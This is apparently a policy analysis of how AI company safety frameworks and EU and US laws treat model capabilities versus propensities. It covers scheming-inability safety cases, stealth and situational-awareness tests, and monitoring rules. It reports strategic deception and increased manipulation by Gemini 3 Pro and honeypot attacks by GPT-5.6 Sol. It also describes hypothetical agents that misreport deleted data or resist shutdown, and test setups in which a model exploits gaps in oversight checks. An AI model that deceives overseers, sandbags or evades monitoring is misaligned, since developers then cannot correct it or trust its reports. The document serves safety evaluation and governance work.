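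On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of stored copies of the model among the new restrictions.

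The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical safeguards, but development of Astra never stopped completely. Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on when the rule began to apply and what counts as specifying safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. But OpenAI had written in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold in this situation. If it had done so with Astra, the halt would have begun that day. OpenAI could answer that the new security requirements were the Critical safeguards, so work that met them could continue. This reading is defensible, but it makes the halt very weak, because a company could write the missing standard on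 the day it needs it and carry on. OpenAI described many of its new controls in August, but version 2 has no list of Critical safeguards to match the ones for High, so outsiders could not check Astra against one.

### The revision that OpenAI promised

In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to connect safeguards in training and deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

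OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by the end of November 2026, so version 2 seems to remain the current text, although the company's practice has moved on from it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system could stop such a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

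OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes reviews of both the model's alignment and the safeguards around it during research, internal deployment and external deployment. During training, when the company is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps the model off the live internet. As the model gains access to more systems, the company must rely more on its alignment. This approach gives propensity a larger role than version 2 does and ties it to affordances, since OpenAI needs better evidence that a model behaves well before giving it wider access.

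OpenAI has also proposed that the industry's first shared threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The trigger would still be capability, but of a very general kind, and developers would have to show that they could monitor the model before going further.

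OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it released the new document. The new framework sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its top level for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word.

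The new framework also adds three levels for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI names misalignment as one possible cause, but defines the levels mostly by ability. A model at the second level, for example, does work broadly equivalent to an expert's and can reliably evade several methods of detection. The definition doesn't include how often the model tries to evade them. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

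### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in much the same way until February 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes the thresholds in version 2.2. The CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

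Version 2.2 also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. This duty to address misalignment was more explicit than the potential response in OpenAI's framework, but it did not require the model to pass any particular propensity test, and it did not apply to models below the threshold.

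The blogger thezvi describes the changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic no longer uses its AI safety levels as the main mechanism and instead asks for analysis and a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and updates it when a new model makes that necessary. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. Anthropic keeps the protections from the old third level for its models, but it has removed cyber operations, which version 2.2 covered, from the list of things to check.

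Version 3.0 makes the affirmative case the general method, in that Anthropic must now argue for safety on the whole of the evidence, which can include a model's propensities at any level of capability. But the new policy does less to force a particular decision. Thezvi's main complaint is that Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, with no fixed gate before a release. Anthropic also withdrew its promise not to release potentially unsafe models, keeping it only for when it is ahead of its competitors. It reasoned that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued.

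Karnofsky thinks the new policy still pushes Anthropic to build and test safeguards. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that the old levels were valuable mainly because they constrained Anthropic. Astra partly supports both views. OpenAI had fixed levels and still found room for interpretation when a model reached the top one, but the level required it to announce this and explain its safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and the other companies

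Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the version in METR's comparison, uses "Critical Capability Levels". DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so. There are levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the misalignment levels are also defined by capabilities.

The misuse levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI leaves out of its Preparedness Framework. The companies' thresholds for biological weapons look alike at first sight, but they measure rather different things:

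| Company and level | Whom the model helps | How much help reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Enough, compared with 2021 tools, to enable them to create a known threat |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
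| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | People with a science education, or experts | Meaningful help with a known threat for the former, or with a new one for the latter |

DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack, so a model could be below the level one year and above it the next even if its abilities stayed the same. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are easier to test because they don't include the number of attackers.

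Microsoft's lowest level for these weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. Taken literally, this wording mixes propensity with capability, because a model that knows the answers but refuses to give them would qualify. Microsoft also commits to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which should prevent it from rating such a model too low if the testers get past the refusals.

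METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development, though METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company loosened its promise. Only seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests. Magic and xAI had thresholds without this commitment, so a model could stay below their thresholds because testers hadn't tried hard enough to bring out its capabilities.

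The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some policies addressed autonomous replication, large-scale persuasion, or models that deceive their developers about their aims. The three policies without capability thresholds came from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's covers insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's also lists unlawful discrimination. A model doesn't need exceptional ability to cause these harms, and the relevant measure is how often it causes them in ordinary use.

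## What do laws, codes and standards say about propensities?

Legislators have mostly made the same choice as the companies. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all regulate the most advanced AI models, and all four decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. The model's capabilities then largely determine what the developer has to do. Propensities appear in these texts more often than one might expect, but mainly as something for the developer to investigate, describe or report.

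### From compute to capability to risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page marks no change to this rule.

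The Act therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The reason for the second step, given in one of the explanatory recitals at the start of the Act, is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an unchanged model can stop meeting the definition when more capable models are released. A model can also qualify as posing systemic risk through its reach in the European market. Neither criterion depends on how the model tends to behave.

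A developer whose model is over the compute line can contest the presumption. The accounting firm EY (2025) reports that the Act lets a developer argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission's guidelines require this argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), although the Act's wording alone might also allow a developer to cite a good propensity, such as a near-perfect record of refusing to help with weapons. A model's behaviour therefore neither puts it in the class nor gets it out. Disregarding refusals is sensible for misuse, since an attacker may be able to train them away.

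Suppose the online shop's coding agent runs on a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train. CSET puts the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, at 10²³, so the model's developer would have duties on transparency and copyright. It would have none of the duties on systemic risk, even if the agent wiped a database in one job out of a hundred. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute.

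The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter would like the class of covered models to track the frontier more closely. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. In a statement published with the final Code, they urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, making it quick to contest the presumption, or adding thresholds based on capabilities. Any of these changes would reduce paperwork for developers of ordinary models, but none would extend the duties to a weaker model with harmful propensities.

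### Ten propensities in the Code

The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is much more interested in propensities than the Act is. Appendix 1 lists possible sources of systemic risk under the headings of capabilities, propensities, and affordances and other context. Its ten propensities, slightly shortened, are:

- misalignment with human intent
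- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive
- a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure the sources of information
- discriminatory bias
- lack of reliable performance
- lawlessness, meaning conduct without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests
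- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, or "power-seeking"
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

The appendix calls the list non-exhaustive, and its items differ in kind. A tester can count how often a model makes up a reference. Misalignment with human values describes the model as a whole, so a tester would have to break it down into particular behaviours before counting anything. Unreliable performance is at least partly a lack of capability. Lawlessness, the most unusual entry, gives testers an outside standard, because they can compare an agent's conduct with what the law would require of a human employee, although someone still has to choose the country and the legal duty.

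Deception appears among both capabilities and propensities. The Code's glossary defines it by behaviour, and includes a model that detects a test and underperforms.

A signatory (a company that has signed the Code) must consider these sources, which include propensities, when it identifies its model's systemic risks. But one of the Code's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". Hallucination and discriminatory bias also occur in weak models, so a company could argue that they are not systemic risks unless high capability makes the resulting harm different in kind or scale. Many of the harms that propensities cause may therefore be excluded before any tier applies.

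### Measure 4.1

Four risks can't drop out, because every signatory must assess them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory needs a way to decide whether it is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, this normally means setting systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for levels of risk that trigger mitigations. The tiers must meet three conditions:

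- They are "defined in terms of model capabilities", and "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

So capabilities are compulsory and propensities are optional. The company's framework must also describe, at a high level, what mitigations each tier will require.

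As an exception, if tiers don't suit a risk, a signatory may use other acceptance criteria, which needn't mention capabilities. But this exception doesn't apply to the four compulsory risks. A company that found discrimination to be a systemic risk could therefore judge that risk entirely by how often its model discriminates, but it couldn't judge loss of control entirely by how often its model resists being shut down. This is rather odd, because loss of control is the compulsory risk that depends most on the model's tendencies. The Code lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its causes.

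Three invented tiers for loss of control show what the rule permits:

| Invented tier | Allowed under Measure 4.1? |
|---|---|
| The model can disable standard monitoring without detection | Yes |
| The model can do this, and attempts it in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks | Yes |
| The model attempts to disable monitoring in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks, whether or not it can succeed | No, because the tier has no capability in it |

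Adding a propensity condition can make a tier less strict. The second tier triggers mitigations later than the first because a model must have both the capability and the propensity. A company using the second tier would rely on a propensity test to exempt a capable model from mitigations, which is where a mistaken test would do the most damage.

Unlike OpenAI's rule on measurable risks, the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable allows them to include a propensity, as long as the company can measure it. In practice, companies have little reason to add one. METR's template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) defines its tiers "based on model capabilities", and its sample tier for cyberattacks begins with a model that can carry out attacks autonomously. OpenAI's exploratory levels for loss of control are also based on capabilities.

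### What signatories must assess

The rest of the chapter gives propensities more weight than the tiers do:

| Step in the Code | Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk (Appendix 1.3) | Must be considered | Must be considered |
| Model tests (Measure 3.2) | Joined to the other properties by "and/or" | Joined to the other properties by "and/or" |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Compulsory | Optional |
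| Report to the EU's AI Office (Measure 7.1) | Description compulsory | Description compulsory |
| Change after the report (Measure 7.6) | A material change can require a new assessment | A material change can require a new assessment |
| Exemption for models similar to a safe one (Appendix 2.2) | Benchmark scores must be no higher, apart from minor increases | No known difference that would materially raise the risk |

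It is hard to read Measure 3.2 as letting a company test capabilities and skip propensities, even though its "and/or" literally allows this. The company must describe the model's propensities to the AI Office before release, and its tests must suit the risk in question. The Code also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that assessed loss of control without examining the model's propensities would have to justify the omission.

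Measure 3.4 also brings in propensity, by requiring an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. For a model that acts on its own, this means either estimating a propensity or assuming the worst case. But the estimate can be as vague as "moderate", and the Code sets no level at which the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

Companies must take the results into account when they decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and must justify how their tiers ensure that it is. If it isn't, they can't proceed until they have restricted the model or added mitigations. An alarming propensity could therefore stop a release even if no tier mentions it, but the company has considerable discretion over what counts as alarming, because it writes and applies the criteria. It could also defend tiers based only on capability as the cautious choice. This defence works for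 a model that has reached a tier, but for a model below it, the company needs a good argument that the model lacks the capability. If that argument is wrong, the model is left without the mitigations or any rule about its behaviour.

If further training makes a model noticeably more inclined to act destructively, and this undermines the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the company must update its report and repeat the full assessment. If the change is deliberate, the company must do both before offering the changed model to customers. Greater access to tools can also trigger this rule, which covers all three factors a developer can influence: capability, propensity and affordance. The company has to add mitigations only if it finds the risk unacceptable in the new assessment.

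The exemption in Appendix 2.2 is weaker on propensities than on capabilities. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model can skip independent outside testing and some reporting. To qualify, its scores on capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible increases. For propensities, the company only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially raise the risk, and a company that has done few propensity tests will know of few differences. The Code's required safety margin for missing information and measurement error helps, but requiring a propensity test would be better.

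Some of the Code's precautions against misbehaving models apply without any prior measurement. The security rules treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, so companies must guard against a model that steals its own weights or sabotages their systems. Companies must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of storage, and 10 days for a death. If a model lies to its developer but causes none of the listed harms, the company doesn't have to report it.

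### What changed in the drafts

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure whether a signatory is meeting its commitments, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. It warned that the final version wouldn't contain KPIs either. A KPI could have set a maximum rate for some harmful behaviour, though it could equally have concerned staffing or paperwork.

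LexisNexis described a 2025 draft of the Code that had developers set their own criteria for when mitigation makes a risk acceptable, with tiers for acceptable and unacceptable risks. Companies still write the tiers under the final Code, which specifies what kind of thing a tier must be. This allows the rules to keep up with new tests, but two companies that sign the Code can tolerate very different behaviour.

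The Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Access to models matters most for propensities, because a regulator can read a company's tiers on paper, but to check a claim that a model rarely deceives its overseers, it needs to run the model many times, preferably in settings the company didn't choose. The chairs of the drafting group doubted that the AI Office had enough people for such work and supported an increase in its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

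### Three American laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the model for similar laws in New York and Illinois. The law, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained or begun to train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the law does not add a capability test. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

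Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations at the time of writing, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering how easily developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on both criteria. Nobody can measure the propensities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a propensity could hardly decide who is covered at that stage, though it could still decide what happens after training.

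| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Extra duties by revenue | No revenue threshold for systemic-risk duties | Above $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not defined | Not defined | No separate definition in the published summary |
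| Is deceiving the developer reportable? | Not by itself | Yes, under certain conditions | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Usual deadline for reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The New York column follows the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the New York law exempts academic institutions, which California's law does not. The details for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General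 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026.

Large developers in California must describe in a framework how they set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they apply mitigations based on assessment results. New York's requirement has almost the same wording. An earlier version of the Californian rule may also have made developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they had done about it, according to amendments described in a California State Assembly committee analysis that appears to be of the same bill. The enacted law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Neither version has an equivalent threshold for propensities. The closest provision requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the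 company's oversight.

### Evading control and deceiving the developer

The American definitions of catastrophic risk depend more on what a model does. They cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

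The size requirement excludes most of the harm that a badly behaved but weak model could do. The weak coding agent in the earlier example harms one shop at a time, so none of its incidents causes a billion dollars in losses, however many there are. California's legislature recognised a related gap when it found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

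"Loss of control" appears separately in the list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report. It counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but California and New York don't define it. Suppose an agent that orders a hospital's medicines doesn't stop when told to, and a patient dies. The agent may have resisted the instruction, or a software fault may have kept the instruction from reaching it. The developer would have to decide whether either case is a loss of control.

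The reporting requirement for deception comes closest to a rule about propensity. All three states require a report when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

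The exclusion for tests has a good purpose, because a developer that had to report every lie in a honeypot test would have a reason to run fewer such tests. But it also keeps much of the best evidence about propensities out of the reports. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks in OpenAI's honeypot tests wouldn't trigger a report. The exclusion wouldn't apply, however, if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test, since nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

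The requirement of increased catastrophic risk makes the model's capability relevant. A weak model that covers up a failed task in an obvious way has deceived its developer, but it has hardly made a catastrophe more likely. The provision also applies to single events, so a developer doesn't have to calculate how often its model deceives it. A report doesn't automatically lead to safeguards; the state reviews it, while the developer follows whatever procedure its own framework contains.

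New York's earlier list of incidents was broader in at least some respects. According to the National Law Review, it included the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The amended law has no separate entry for failed controls, and the theft or escape of weights counts under its own entry only if someone dies or is injured. The change brought New York into line with California, but it means some early warnings no longer have to be reported. The European Code is stronger here, because a model copying its own weights in a serious breach must be reported even if no one is injured.

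### Making companies keep their own promises

The American laws could still make a company's own limits on propensities enforceable, because all three states require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois can each seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that it wouldn't release an agent that attempts sabotage in more than one in 100,000 tasks, New York's attorney general could sue the company for releasing one.

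Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor, who can't have a financial interest in the developer, must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. This would make a promise about propensity much easier to check, but it also gives companies a reason to make such promises vague or leave them out. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore help most where a company has already decided to commit itself.

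Legislators have been more willing to directly regulate the conduct of narrower products, such as companion chatbots. For frontier models, neither the EU's Act and Code nor the three state laws set a maximum rate for any harmful tendency.

### Room for a formal standard

A technical standard could supply such a limit without a new law. According to the EU Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. A harmonised European standard would also carry a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. The three American laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body set a maximum rate at which coding agents may delete data without asking, those developers would have to explain how they were addressing it, but they wouldn't necessarily have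 to meet it.

Several bodies could write a standard on propensities. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, develops standards to support the AI Act. It has worked mainly on the Act's separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. SC 42 is the AI committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular model must behave. Another such body is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1, deals with misuse.

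None of this establishes whether a pass mark for a propensity is being developed. Standards committees often circulate drafts among their members long before they invite public comment, so members could discuss a pass mark for some time before outsiders see it.

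## Can inability to scheme replace evidence about a model's aims?

Google DeepMind defines even its misalignment thresholds by capability. It reasons that a model can secretly work against its developer only if it understands its own situation, for example that people are watching it and can retrain it, and can act without their noticing. If the model lacks either ability, the developer doesn't need to know its aims.

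### The argument in premises

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues set out a version of this argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which appeared in November 2024. They split the risk from scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, into three factors:

*chance of catastrophe through scheming = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance of catastrophe, if it does*

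The middle factor is a propensity. No factor can be larger than 1, so a small first factor keeps the product small whatever the other two are. If a developer is 98% sure that its model can't scheme, the chance of catastrophe through scheming is at most 2%, even if every model that could scheme would. If the developer is only 10% sure, the limit is 90%, and the developer needs evidence about the other factors. Even 2% is far too high for a catastrophe, so an argument that rests on the first factor alone requires near-certainty that the model can't scheme.

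Balesni and colleagues call this ability scheming reasoning. A model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must first realise that someone with opposing goals can interfere with it. It must then choose a response and carry it out. It could play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change what its overseers want. The model might reason openly in its written output, disguise its reasoning there, or reason without writing anything down.

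The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model fails tests of scheming reasoning.
2. The tests measure the ability they are meant to measure.
3. The testers have brought out the most the model can realistically do, and the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).
4. A model without this ability is very unlikely to cause the catastrophes that people fear from scheming.

*Conclusion:* the chance of catastrophe through scheming is low, whatever the model's aims.

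The argument that a model can't scheme is a special case of the general inability argument, but its third premise is harder to support. In a test of some other ability, such as hacking, a developer could rule out sandbagging by showing that the model can't scheme. Balesni and colleagues note that the developer can't do this when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. The developer then has to find other evidence, for example by training the model on good solutions to similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

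### Google DeepMind's safety case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Their safety case was meant to establish that the model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two main claims:

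- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first claim relies on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. Phuong and colleagues considered three kinds of harm: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

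For the second claim, they built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the situational awareness test, a setting limits the length of the model's answers so severely that it can't complete its task. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings. In the stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and has to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit the gaps.

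These are capability tests. In the stealth tests, the testers supply the devious objective, so a good score shows that the model can get round oversight when given a reason to. It doesn't show that the model would look for one.

Scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, so the argument still holds if the tests are wrong about only one of them. Suppose the tests find that a model lacks both abilities, and each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both findings are wrong is only 1%. But a single cause, such as poor elicitation or sandbagging, could spoil both sets of tests, and the chance could then be close to 10%.

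Barrett's team of six spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case, with little access to Google DeepMind. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show these abilities on these tasks, but only weakly support the more important claim that it lacks them in real use. The situational awareness tests cover a narrow range of behaviour, the stealth tests overlap more than one would expect from their number, and nothing proves that the model wasn't sandbagging.

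Barrett and colleagues also found it unclear which system the safety case covers. The tests might be weak evidence about a model with more tools and a long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Both questions concern affordances, and a model needs much less skill to do damage if it has access to important systems.

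The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, but they held it to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was research. Still, an argument has to meet that standard if a company wants to use it in place of evidence about a model's aims.

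### The instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind put the same idea into its safety framework in February 2025. The first version had mainly addressed misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out the means to an end.

A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when this remains true even though the company monitors its outputs, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Neither definition includes the model's aims, and Google DeepMind expressly gave no opinion on how likely a model was to undermine control on purpose.

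The company has changed these levels twice since:

| Version | Status of the levels | What the first level triggers | What the second level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | An "initial approach" | Automated monitoring of the chain of thought in high-stakes deployments | Nothing yet, only "future work" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Illustrative only" | Such monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments | Still "future work" |
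| 3.1 (April 2026) | One "Tracked Capability Level", for significant rather than severe risks | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, and safeguards if that risk is unacceptable | No longer among the listed levels |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 looks like a retreat from version 2.0, but a smaller one than the table suggests, because version 2.0 also had a passage saying only that monitoring "may be applied".

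Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is harder to judge. It keeps the Level 1 definition almost word for word but gives it a lower rank, and the company now relies on its thresholds for automated AI research to flag severe risks from misalignment. But unlike version 3.0, it has a rule for deciding whether the risk at the stealth and situational awareness level is acceptable.

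Under that rule, Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its capability levels safe enough to develop and release, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, the company can justify external release or high-risk internal use in two ways. It can show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, taking the model's propensities into account, or it can judge that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make misalignment a material risk. Both also require adequate security.

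The latest framework calls for evidence about propensities, but only once a model can scheme. The definition contains no test score, so it leaves much to the company's judgement. It also describes stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which is a lower bar than the top human-level stealth in the safety case. A model could meet the framework's definition of stealth without reaching the level in the safety case, and Google DeepMind has used the same tests for both.

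### What the tests found in Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither instrumental reasoning level. An earlier, similar version solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, though it was notably better at two situational awareness tests and much worse at one stealth test. Each model in the comparison had 50 attempts, except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company didn't say how many tests a model would have to solve to reach a level.

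To examine propensity directly, outside testers gave the model opportunities to gain an advantage by deceiving people about what it had done, and to sabotage AI research when nobody was monitoring it. They found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google DeepMind's experts agreed that such deception could occasionally affect users when the model works as an agent, but concluded that it was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The company therefore discounted evidence of a bad propensity because of a capability result.

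This reasoning is sensible for severe harm, as far as the tests can be trusted. Catching the deception is some evidence that the model wasn't very stealthy, though professional testers looking for deception will catch more of it than ordinary users do. The reasoning is weak for lesser harm. If the shop's coding agent reports that it restored a backup when it actually deleted the orders, the owner has a serious problem, and the agent didn't need exceptional stealth to cause it.

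The report treats manipulation similarly. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers told it to persuade people and when they didn't. A study with 610 participants found no significant difference in how well the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Because the threshold concerns misuse, Google DeepMind relied mainly on the participant study, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold despite its greater propensity to manipulate.

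These results describe one model from late 2025. Nobody can carry them over to its successors without repeating the tests.

### Harm without concealment

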